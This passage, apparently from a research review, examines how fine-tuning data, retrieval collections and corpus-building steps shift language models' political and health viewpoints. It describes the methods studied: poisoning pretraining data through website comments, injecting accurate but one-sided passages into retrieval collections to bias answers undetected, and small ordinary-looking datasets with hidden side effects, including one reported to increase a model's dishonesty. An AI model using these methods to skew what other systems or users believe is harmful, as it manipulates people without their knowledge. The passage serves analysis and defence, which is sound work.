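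The balanced set also matters for interpreting the most alarming results. Graham and colleagues asked each model leading questions about far-right and far-left views. Some answers from models trained on right-leaning text presented racial differences in intelligence as largely inherited, and some from models trained on left-leaning text defended political violence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the extremity of answers to the far-right questions rose from 0.14 to 0.40 after right-leaning economics training. On the far-left questions, it rose from 0.11 to 0.37 after left-leaning training.

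But balanced training raised the far-right score to 0.29, and right-leaning training raised the far-left score to 0.31. A political slant can't explain a shift toward the opposite extreme. Fine-tuning probably also made the model less likely to challenge extreme premises, a side effect that other researchers have found with many kinds of training data.

### Business advice and food safety

Graham and colleagues also built sets that resemble what a company might use. One had 62 questions about practical finance, such as pricing and revenue forecasts. Its right-leaning and left-leaning versions produced average shifts of -0.135 and +0.131, about three quarters as large as those from the academic economics answers. Another had about 50 answers in the voice of a human-resources consultant, which tended to treat workplace problems as systemic. It moved the model left by 0.152, 90% as far as the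 left-leaning economics answers did. The workplace result is less surprising than the finance result because some of the workplace answers take a side on contested subjects such as pronouns.

In a further experiment, on science and pseudoscience, the team prepared three sets of answers to 100 questions about food safety: one plainly scientific, one accurate but in the voice of a wellness magazine, and one false. They trained models on these sets and scored the models' answers on other subjects from 0 (evidence-based in style) to 1 (credulous). Training on the accurate wellness answers raised the score by 0.48 on health, 0.46 on hiring, and 0.27 on supposedly neutral questions about hobbies and games. The rise on neutral questions suggests that much of what spread was a tone of voice.

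A more informative test used 40 prompts in which users described delusions or harmful intentions, such as giving up insulin. A judge scored how firmly the model objected, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.74. The score rose to 0.82 after training on the scientific answers, but fell to 0.58 after training on the accurate wellness answers and to 0.10 after the false ones. Training on 50 pieces of marketing for food supplements, whose claims all had research support, lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.59. Checking the facts in the accurate wellness answers or the marketing would not have revealed the problem.

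The drop isn't limited to health-related training. Training on the right-leaning finance answers lowered the score too, to 0.51. Anyone who trains a model on the remedy archive would have good reason to test how it responds to a user who wants to stop taking a prescribed medicine, even if no passage in the archive mentions stopping one.

These changes are hard to spot with ordinary tests of ability. Training on the false food-safety answers lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems by 16.2 percentage points, but every other training set changed it by one point or less.

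### Few-shot prompting as a preview

Predicting side effects using little compute would let developers reject a dataset before training on it. Graham and colleagues tried few-shot prompting, which means putting a few examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. They gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training answers and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on every subject. On new economics questions, this reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning. The right-leaning examples moved the model by -0.21, compared with -0.26 for fine-tuning, and the left-leaning ones by +0.17, compared with +0.24.

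On other subjects, the preview came much closer to the fine-tuning result for left-leaning examples than for right-leaning ones. Across the ten ideological subjects, left-leaning examples moved the model by about +0.15, compared with about +0.20 for fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples moved it by only about -0.01, compared with about -0.20. On criminal justice, right-leaning examples moved the model left by 0.11, while fine-tuning moved it right by 0.31, so the amplification was -0.42.

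Graham and colleagues say that few-shot prompting previews the direction of fine-tuning's effects, but warn that fine-tuning can also shift subjects that prompting leaves alone. Their figures support using prompting as a warning sign, but a lack of change after prompting doesn't show that fine-tuning is safe. The prompted model is also given only five examples, while the fine-tuned one is trained on 200 examples in four passes, so amplification may reflect the number of examples as well as the method.

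### Mixing in generic data

The team tested dilution as a remedy by mixing each set of 200 slanted economics answers with 200 ordinary exchanges about subjects such as programming and productivity, then repeating the training. The leftward shift on the ten subjects halved, from +0.20 to +0.10, but remained significant on all ten. The rightward shift almost disappeared, shrinking from -0.20 to -0.02, and remained significant only on the environment and on science and technology. The right-leaning model's extremity on the far-right questions also fell, from 0.40 to 0.22, closer to the original model's 0.14.

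Graham and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the left lean that GPT-4.1 had before training. This is plausible, especially because GPT-4.1 itself wrote the generic answers, so training on them would tend to move the model back towards its original way of answering.

They tried only this one-to-one mixture. Chen and colleagues found that a slant could persist despite much heavier dilution in Llama 2, but their examples were openly political. It remains unclear how much generic data would remove the leftward shift from the economics answers, or whether that amount would also erase what the developer wanted the model to learn.

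### Sports teams and bird names

Narrow training can also change political answers without moving them clearly left or right. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on two sets of about 100 examples. Each example was a question about the model's favourite sports team, answered with only a team's name. The answers in one set were teams from the American South, and those in the other were teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first set to make the model more conservative and the second more liberal.

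Both fine-tuned models changed, but in much the same way. Terry asked them and the original model for nine political ratings from 0 to 9. On eight of the nine questions, the original gave the same rating at least 95% of the time, while the fine-tuned models' ratings were more spread out. Both fine-tuned models gave ratings more favorable to gun rights than the original did, a conservative position in the United States, but also more favorable to abortion, a liberal one.

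Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions of any kind, since the original usually denied having any, or that they may have become less coherent. When Terry asked them to justify unusual ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. The contrast between the two sets may also have been weak. Several Southern states have a coastline, and a team's name carries far less political information than a paragraph about taxation.

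Other narrow training sets have changed models much more recognisably. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century bird names. According to Terry, the model then acted as if it came from that century on other subjects too.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for other small sets of ordinary-looking examples that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They collected 6,575 sets across eight behaviours, including a nineteenth-century manner. They selected the sets by their effect on one small model, but 85% of the sets that produced the nineteenth-century manner also did so in all five other models tested.

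These side effects are hard to foresee by reading the data. Ye and colleagues showed some of the sets to 21 machine-learning researchers, who 63% of the time picked a behaviour the set actually produced. Guessing would have given 50%, and a leading AI model scored 86%.

Because the team deliberately searched for such sets, their number is weak evidence of how often ordinary training data has similar effects. But Ye and colleagues cite a case from practice, Anthropic's report that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 increased dishonesty. Many of the effects in Ye and colleagues' own collection were modest, and some did not reappear when the team repeated the training. That is a reason for caution about Graham and colleagues' exact figures, which come from one training run on each GPT-4.1 dataset.

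### Political and neutral training data

One larger experiment seems to contradict the idea that models pick up a slant from their training text. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small models on four pairs of datasets. Each pair contained one political and one neutral dataset for the same kind of task. For example, they paired news articles with film reviews, and political questions and answers with mathematics problems. They then collected 2,693 results on the Political Compass Test, using different prompts and settings.

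The political sets significantly changed a score in 24 of 32 cases, and the neutral sets in 26. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the political content of the training data made no difference. But these counts measure only how often scores changed, and in many cases the two kinds of data had different effects. For instance, a version of Gemma trained on film reviews and another trained on news articles ended up 2.35 points apart on the social scale. The direction of these differences varied across models and tasks.

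There was also little reason to expect a fixed direction, because Kamal and colleagues didn't choose their political sets to favour one side. Their news articles, for example, came from the left, the right and the centre. They compared political text with non-political text, whereas Graham and colleagues compared left-leaning answers with right-leaning ones. A slant could therefore spread in Graham's experiment even if it played no part in Kamal's results.

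The two studies agree where they overlap. Training on the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1's economic score from -8.38 to -3.50 on the same questionnaire, so training can move the score even without an intended slant. The effect of the slant is the difference between the score after training on the right-leaning set (-4.00) and the score after training on the left-leaning set (-10.00). Terry also compared two opposed sets and found little difference, but those examples gave the model much less information.

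Differences between the models may also explain part of the disagreement. Kamal and colleagues used models with 4 to 8 billion weights, and the effect in Gemma-3 suggests that smaller models may shift less. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues shifted a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 in the intended direction. The questionnaire is also unreliable for AI models, because rewording the prompt often changes their scores. Training Kamal and colleagues' models on left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the same texts would be a more direct check.

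### The persona explanation

One explanation for the spread is that a model learns in pretraining to represent what sort of person is writing. This helps it predict text, because a writer's vocabulary, tastes and opinions tend to go together. Researchers call this implied author a persona. Fine-tuning on 200 right-leaning economics answers makes those answers more probable. It could do this by adjusting the model's response to each question separately, or by making one kind of author more likely in general. The second change would make all 200 answers more probable at once, and it would also change the model's answers about prisons and schools.

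Some details of the experiments fit this explanation. After training on snobbish answers about classical music, GPT-4.1 took conservative positions on gender identity but moved slightly left on the environment. These positions resemble the views of an opinionated professor more than a party platform. The model trained on right-leaning economics accepted claims about race and intelligence when they sounded academic, but it resisted conspiracy theories.

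The style of the training text also mattered. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in a chatbot's usual conversational style, keeping the arguments the same, the rightward shift shrank from -0.20 to -0.13 and the leftward shift from +0.20 to +0.16. This would be expected if a text's style helps to identify its author. The persona explanation also easily accounts for the old bird names, since almost anyone who routinely used them would have lived in the nineteenth century.

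But these interpretations came after the results, and one can easily imagine a persona to fit almost any mixture of opinions. A simpler mechanism may explain some of the findings. When the researchers asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, the original model chose "right" over "left" 45% of the time, and the model trained on left-leaning economics answers chose it 36% of the time. An economist's outlook has no bearing on which way to turn, so the shift probably comes from an association between the political and physical meanings of "left".

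Ye and colleagues suggest that side effects like these could be explained by ordinary learning from the patterns in the data, or by the geometry of a model's internal representations, instead of by personas. Graham and colleagues say in their workshop slides that they don't really know the mechanism.

Researchers could test the persona explanation directly by finding a pattern of activity inside the model that goes with the supposed persona, then suppressing it. If the answers about prisons returned to normal while the economics answers kept their slant, the explanation would be much stronger. Graham and colleagues cite research that found such patterns in models that became broadly harmful after training on insecure computer code, but they leave the same test of ideological shifts to future work. In a simpler test, people would read only the training examples and predict the model's opinions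 on other subjects before anyone measured them. The team also did not test models that reason at length before answering. That reasoning might lead a model to treat a question about prisons as unrelated to its economics training, or it might instead produce better arguments for the same slant.

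## How does retrieval from a chosen collection change an answer?

A retrieval collection can influence an answer only through the few passages that reach the model. Its effect depends on which passages the retriever selects and how the model uses them. This effect is easier to isolate than the effect of training text, because a researcher can change the collection and ask the same model the same question again.

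### From collection to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A small network called an encoder turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. A second encoder embedded the question. The system scored each passage by multiplying each number in its embedding by the matching number in the question's embedding and adding up the products. The highest-scoring passages, usually five or ten, went to a language model with 400 million weights, which wrote the answer. An older retriever, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question and uses no embeddings.

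Lewis and colleagues combined the retriever and the model in one formula:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is a possible answer and $z$ is one of the top-ranked passages. The retriever gives each passage a weight, $p(z \mid x)$, which grows with the passage's score. The probability that the model gives the answer after processing the question and that passage is $p(y \mid x, z)$. The formula multiplies the two for each passage and adds the results, giving a weighted average.

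Suppose the retriever finds one favourable passage about the herbal remedy, with a weight of 0.8, and one sceptical passage, with a weight of 0.2. The model answers "yes, it works" with probability 0.9 after the favourable passage and 0.3 after the sceptical one. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.78. If the weights were swapped, the same model would say "yes" with probability 0.42.

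The answer also depends on the model's stored knowledge, through the term $p(y \mid x, z)$. In one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that the system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A passage about Ernest Hemingway also prompted the model to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises*, which it could then complete without further help from the passage.

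Many later systems are simpler. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) describes one that gives the model the question and all the retrieved passages together, as a single text. No explicit weight controls how much each passage counts, and the model may combine the passages or ignore some of them. The formula no longer gives the exact probability of an answer, but it is still useful for separating the retriever's contribution from the model's.

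### Swapping the collection

Lewis and colleagues tested the same model with two collections, a copy of Wikipedia from 2016 and one from 2018. They listed 82 world leaders' posts whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" With the 2016 copy, the system named the 2016 leader 70% of the time and the 2018 leader only 4% of the time. With the 2018 copy, it named the 2018 leader 68% of the time and the 2016 leader only 12% of the time.

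The team did not retrain the model between the two runs, so the change in its answers must have come from the collection. But the questions were well suited to retrieval, because each had one short answer that an up-to-date encyclopedia would normally state plainly. On a disputed subject, the passages may disagree, so the answer depends much more on which ones the model is given.

### Five passages from the remedy archive

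If a system draws five passages at random for each answer from the remedy archive, where 80% are favourable, about 33% of its answers would be based only on favourable passages (0.8⁵). The rest would draw on at least one sceptical passage, so a person who asks many questions would see some doubts, but sceptical passages would outnumber favourable ones only about 6% of the time.

However, a retriever selects passages that resemble the question rather than drawing at random. The question "Why does this remedy relieve joint pain so well?" resembles an enthusiastic testimonial more than a report of a failed trial. If that wording raised the favourable share among the likely passages from 80% to 95%, all five retrieved passages would be favourable 77% of the time (0.95⁵), even though the archive hadn't changed.

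The rise to 95% is only an illustration, and the measured effect for political questions is much smaller. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested six retrievers on about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning sources. They had an AI model write 3,723 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same aspect of the same news story, but one was worded as a left-leaning person might ask it and the other as a right-leaning person might. In one pair, about a proposed minimum wage of $10.10, the left-leaning question was whether it was a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning question was whether it would unfairly distribute job losses.

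All six retrievers returned more articles that matched the question's lean. The researchers measured the lean of ten results as the share of right-leaning articles minus the share of left-leaning ones. This measure differed by 0.023 to 0.045 between the two versions of a question. The largest difference is equivalent to replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in roughly every four or five searches. A shift of that size would raise the favourable share in the remedy example from 80% to about 82%, and the chance of five favourable passages from 33% to 37%.

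When Tang and colleagues statistically controlled for how partisan each question's vocabulary was, most of the gap remained, so word choice explains only part of the effect. Real questions from two political forums on Reddit produced a gap in the same direction, although these questions differed in subject as well as in political lean. The study measured only which articles were retrieved, so it doesn't show how much the answers would have changed.

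The same team found that a question's wording can affect the quality of the results as well as their slant. When they rewrote health questions with features of African American Language, a variety of English, all six retrievers ranked the matching doctor's reply lower. The rewriting was automatic and sometimes clumsy, which probably exaggerated the gap, but real questions showed a similar gap.

### Passages that contradict stored knowledge

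Once a passage reaches the model, it may conflict with what the model would have answered on its own. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied this with 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They asked each model the question first without a passage, then with one that contained either the original answer or an altered one. Some changes were slight, while others made a number ten times too large or replaced a name with a comical one.

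The table covers cases where either the model's own answer or the passage was right, but not both. In the remaining cases, the model gave a third answer.

| Model | Passage wrong: model repeats it | Passage wrong: model keeps its right answer | Passage right: model uses it | Passage right: model keeps its wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% | 5% |
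| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 39% | 86% | 7% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 79% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% | 6% |

The paper's abstract reports that models accept wrong passages over 60% of the time, but only two of the six models did so. Claude Opus accepted them half as often, and it used correct passages just as often as GPT-4o did. A model can therefore get better at rejecting wrong passages without getting worse at using correct ones.

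Implausible passages were less likely to override the model's answer. For example, when asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg on its own. It changed its answer to 30 mg, the reference answer, when given the original passage. It also accepted a false figure of 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg. This offers some protection against absurd errors, but less against plausible ones, which readers are also likely to miss.

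Models were also more likely to follow a passage when they had given their own answer a low probability. A system using the remedy archive would probably follow the archive closely if the remedy were obscure, because the model would have learned little about it in training. Five favourable passages about aspirin would probably have less effect, because the model would have learned far more about aspirin.

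*FineTuneBench* (2024) warns of the opposite problem, that models do not reliably follow retrieved information, especially when it conflicts with their pretraining. But in Wu and colleagues' test, models rarely kept a wrong answer when the passage was right, though they sometimes gave an answer that matched neither the passage nor their original answer. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues in which older models, by contrast, relied much more on what they had learned in training than on altered facts in a passage.

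Tests with invented errors are artificial, and misleading text on the web usually looks different. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, and 16,331 related Reddit posts. Five models judged each claim true or false. Without retrieval, they were right 61% to 75% of the time. With five retrieved posts per claim, every model's accuracy fell, by 1 to 6 percentage points, even though the prompt warned that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong.

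When the researchers gave the models only misleading posts, accuracy fell sharply, to between 28% and 46%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. But the researchers had classified a post as misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. The result therefore shows that text that misleads one model often misleads others, but it doesn't measure how much harm a typical post does. Only 11% of the posts were misleading, while 72% were irrelevant. Still, when the system retrieved five posts per claim, 45% of the claims came with at least one misleading post.

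Some of those posts were accurate. For a claim about job growth in the 2000s, the retriever found a post that correctly reported lower job creation in 2024. A model that applied the 2024 figures to the claim would reach the wrong verdict without repeating any false statement.

Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so their exact rates are a poor guide to current systems.

### Articles about Covid-19 treatments

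A collection can also influence emphasis and opinion, which are harder to measure than a dose. In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this influence using 1,117 academic articles about Covid-19 from 2020 to 2022. About a tenth of the articles promoted treatments that health agencies had not approved, such as the antimalarial drug hydroxychloroquine. The rest were in line with official standards.

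The researchers looked for groups of word pairs that tended to appear in the same articles. A specialist then read the articles that used each group most and gave the group a label. This produced three "dimensions", each with two ends, and the team chose the five most typical texts for each end. Four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small version of Qwen2.5) answered questions about these subjects, first without any passages and then with passages from one end of one dimension.

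To see whether the answers had moved towards the texts, the team embedded both and calculated their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two embeddings, $a \cdot b$ is the sum of products that Lewis and colleagues' retriever used, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The table gives the averages for the four models with an ordinary prompt.

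| Label of the texts | Model alone | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed treatments | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Broad focus, including mental health | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Research ethics | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Comparative treatment analysis | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Statistical rigour | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Dissemination of science | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Similarity rose for five of the six groups, by up to 0.10. When the team also described the target viewpoint in the prompt and told the models to reflect it, retrieval raised the averages by 0.05 to 0.13. Salari and colleagues conclude that the models' answers align with the ideology of the retrieved texts.

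The figures are weak evidence for that conclusion, because cosine similarity mostly reflects subject and wording. The sentences "hydroxychloroquine reduces deaths" and "hydroxychloroquine does not reduce deaths" probably have similar embeddings, since they share a subject and almost all their words. The models already scored at least 0.73 on average before receiving any text. The largest rise was for texts about the pandemic's effects on mental health, a topic rather than a side in the dispute over treatments.

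The experiment's design also made some rise in the scores almost inevitable. The ordinary prompt told the models to use only the retrieved passages, and the researchers then compared the answers with the same texts those passages came from. A model that accurately summarised an article in order to criticise it could also have scored higher.

One of the paper's examples shows that similarity to a set of texts can differ from agreement with them. Without retrieval, Gemini's answer was that trials did not support hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin, an antibiotic. When the prompt described the viewpoint of the disputed articles, still without retrieval, its answer was that the combination was potentially effective. But Gemini's average similarity to the disputed-treatment texts was lower with that prompt (0.75) than with the ordinary one (0.81). The averages cover many answers, so one reversal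 is not conclusive, but a good measure of ideology should normally rise when a model's answers start to support the view being measured.

In a July 2026 follow-up, *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues repeated the test at five temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At 0.1, it nearly always picks the most probable token, while at 0.9 it picks less probable ones more often. At every temperature, answers written with retrieval were more similar to the texts than those written without it. With retrieval, similarity was lowest at 0.1. It peaked at 0.5 when the prompt described the viewpoint and at 0.9 when it did not.

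These differences were small. With retrieval and a description of the viewpoint, Qwen's similarity peaked at 0.864 and stayed above 0.85 at every temperature. Telling GPT-4o mini to remain neutral lowered its similarity, particularly in vocabulary. Salari and colleagues acknowledge that similarity scores may not be enough and that people may need to evaluate the findings. A much more direct test would be to ask people whether each answer recommends the treatment, without telling them which collection the answer came from.

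### Stereotypes

Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this difficulty, because the researcher can count how often the model picks each answer. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) used questions that a model might answer by relying on a stereotype. In one example, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the question is who the secretary was. The text doesn't identify the secretary, so the correct answer is "unknown".

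The researchers assembled 66,695 short sentences, such as "women don't know how to drive" and its reverse, "men don't know how to drive". They let each model retrieve ten sentences from the stereotyped half, the reversed half or the whole collection. They scored bias by comparing a model's accuracy on questions where the stereotype and its reverse point to different people. A score of zero means no consistent lean, and a positive score means a lean towards the historically advantaged group.

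On the unclear questions about gender, GPT-3.5 scored 5.2 without retrieval, 14.5 with the stereotyped sentences and 4.5 with the reversed ones. An instruction-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion weights scored -2.4 without retrieval, 4.6 with the stereotyped sentences and -8.4 with the reversed ones. The two collections moved the same model's score in opposite directions, so the content of the sentences must have mattered, and not just the extra text in the prompt.

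The paper's results are more mixed than its summary, which says that stereotyped documents amplified every type of bias. On unclear questions about age, GPT-3.5's bias score fell from 41.8 to 32.6 with the stereotyped sentences, and Llama 3's fell from 31.3 to 27.7. Both scores started high, so they may have had less room to rise. Bias rose sharply with the first few retrieved sentences and then tended to fall after about five, perhaps because the later ones were less relevant. The collection consisted of bare generalisations about groups of people, which few organisations would deliberately put in a search tool, so ordinary documents would probably have a weaker effect.

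### True but one-sided passages

A collection can distort an answer even if every statement in it is true. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, studied the effect of adding accurate passages that present only one side of an open question. They used 452 such questions and a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. The added passages moved the answers towards the chosen side in all three models tested, from Llama 3 with 8 billion weights to the much larger GPT-4.1. An instruction to think critically did not prevent this.

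Fact-checking did not expose the added passages. An automatic fact-checker could not reach a verdict on most sentences in either the added passages or the original pages. Of the sentences it could judge, it rated 73% to 79% in the added passages as supported, compared with 63% in the original pages. The distortion came from what the passages left out, which a tool that checks one sentence at a time cannot detect.

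Wu and Saxena also used embeddings to measure the shift, but designed their score to separate supporting passages from opposing ones. Its rankings agreed closely with those from GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly passages supported or opposed a position, with a correlation of 0.90. That makes their score better evidence of a change in viewpoint than plain cosine similarity, though a language model's ratings are not the same as people's.

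Their proposed defence, BiasDef, assesses the viewpoint and relevance of the candidate passages together and filters out those with a suspicious pattern. It reduced the bias in the answers more than sixfold and kept more of the original passages than other filters did. They present it as a prototype for detecting passages that somebody has added to a mixed collection. It may be less useful when the collection was one-sided from the start. In the remedy archive, for example, the 200 sceptical passages are the unusual ones, so filtering out unusual viewpoints could make the answers more favourable.

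The same concern applies to systems whose operators openly select their sources, such as Truth Search AI, Truth Social's search tool. Some researchers have instead designed retrievers to return varied opinions, but a retriever can only find opinions in its collection.

### Retrieval compared with further training

To help a model answer questions about new documents, people can put the documents in a searchable collection or train the model on them. Ovadia and colleagues compared the two methods on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training had ended. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers tested three models with 7 billion weights each. For the training method, they continued pretraining the models on either the original Wikipedia passages or those passages plus ten paraphrases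 of each.

| Model | No additions | Retrieval | Training on passages | Training with paraphrases | Training with paraphrases, plus retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval worked best for every model by a wide margin. Training on the passages alone added little, and it made Llama 2 worse. Adding paraphrases helped, but the results were still far below those from retrieval. Combining training with retrieval worked less well than retrieval alone, so the training seems to have slightly damaged the models' ability to use the passages.

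GPT-4 wrote the test questions from individual passages in the collection, which favoured retrieval because the retriever could find a passage containing each answer. But retrieval also did better than further training on most of the school and university subjects that Ovadia and colleagues tested, where the models already had some knowledge. On anatomy questions without examples in the prompt, Mistral's score rose from 55.6% to 68.1% with retrieval and to 57.0% with further training.

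Later tests suggest that the gap depends heavily on the form of the training text. In the experiment on events of 2024 described earlier, fine-tuning on questions and answers beat retrieval, though the practice questions closely resembled the test questions. Training on large sets of synthetic passages has also worked without retrieval. Training can add facts, but it takes far more preparation than putting the documents in a searchable store.

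Retrieval is the obvious choice for finding a detail that only one passage in the remedy archive mentions, such as the size of a trial. It is much less suitable for questions about the whole archive, such as how many authors in it doubt the remedy. Five passages are a very small sample of 1,000, and a third of the time none of the five would express doubt. Training on the archive would expose the model to all 200 sceptical passages, but it would not give the model a reliable count either. To get one, somebody would have to classify every passage and add up the results.

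## How does a corpus come to carry a viewpoint?

A corpus can favour one side of a dispute even if its builders took no interest in the dispute. Before a text reaches a training corpus, someone has to write it and put it online, the website has to let a developer's software copy it, and the developer's filters have to keep it. If any of these steps loses more texts from one side than from the other, the balance of the corpus changes.

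When each stage of collection loses more texts from one side than the other, the imbalances multiply. Suppose people write 1,000 texts in favour of the herbal remedy and 1,000 against it. Enthusiasts put 80% of theirs on open websites, while sceptics write mostly for medical journals and leave only 40% outside a paywall. That leaves 800 favourable texts and 400 sceptical ones. Website owners let AI developers copy 90% of the favourable texts and half of the sceptical ones, which leaves 720 and 200. Filters for spam and bad formatting then keep 50% of the favourable texts and 45% of the sceptical ones. The corpus ends up with 360 favourable texts and 90 sceptical ones, the same four-to-one majority as the remedy archive, although opinion was evenly divided and no step selected texts for their viewpoint.

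In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text could enter training data through readers' comments, which let people put text on websites they don't own. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training text for language models. Software that extracts a page's text kept 72% of the comments they inserted into saved copies, and the filters used for Olmo 3 kept 5.5% of the remaining pages. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%. Advertisements hardly ever get in, because the version of the page that Common Crawl saves doesn't include their text.

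### Websites that turn away AI crawlers

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. Website owners can list the crawlers they want to keep out in a public file called robots.txt. The file cannot block a crawler. However, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites research which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed it.

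In September 2025, about a tenth of the million most popular websites blocked GPTBot, the crawler that collects training text for OpenAI. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political lean and factual reliability, and found that 34.2% blocked it. The share varied widely with the type of outlet.

| Rating of the outlet | Share that shuts out GPTBot |
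|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found a similar gap using ratings from the same website. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023, while the share of misinformation sites stayed below 10%. Some sites also block crawlers at the server, where the gap was narrower. For example, 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers this way.

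The effect of these refusals on the corpora is less clear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl. The share of text from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from strongly partisan outlets rose from 19.3% to 24.8% on the right and from 18.9% to 22.4% on the left. These partisan figures are probably shares of the news text rather than of the whole corpus, since news makes up only a small part of the web. Refusals can't explain the whole change, because few sites refused AI crawlers before August 2023, when OpenAI announced that it would respect such refusals. The corpus also improved slightly by one measure, as the share of FineWeb that an automatic grader rated educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then.

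A developer with enough money can license some of the missing news. *The Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers block most AI crawlers but allow OpenAI's under licensing agreements. The corpora behind the largest commercial models may therefore contain reputable journalism that public corpora lack, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

### Quality filters

Early filters for web text were crude, and their effects on viewpoint were mostly accidental. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, which Google researchers had made from one month of Common Crawl. The filters dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences and pages that a program did not recognise as English. They also dropped every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words, most of them sexual or obscene.

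The word list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The removed pages were therefore more than three times as long, on average, as those that remained, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word. The filter removed a disproportionate share of text in African American English and of text about gay, lesbian and transgender people. Because it checked only for listed words, it could not distinguish pornography from pages about health or civil rights that may use the same words.

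C4 is also skewed geographically. In a sample of its pages, 51.3% came from servers in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many. A server's location is only a rough guide to where the author lives, but that is unlikely to explain such large differences.

The mixture of sources can also give a corpus an attitude. In paragraphs of C4 that mention the word "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally charged words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from *The New York Times* and absent in articles from the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera, so a different balance of news sources could produce a corpus with a different attitude. A question-answering model that Dodge and colleagues tested also favoured "Jewish" over "Arab", although this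 does not prove that C4 caused the model's bias.

Later developers replaced many fixed rules with classifiers like Olmo 3's, which learn from examples of good text, so the choice of examples affects what text they keep. According to the survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), Gururangan and colleagues found in 2022 that classifiers trained on Wikipedia and on pages popular with Reddit users favoured text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Lucy and colleagues found in 2024 that quality filters often systematically excluded particular communities and subjects.

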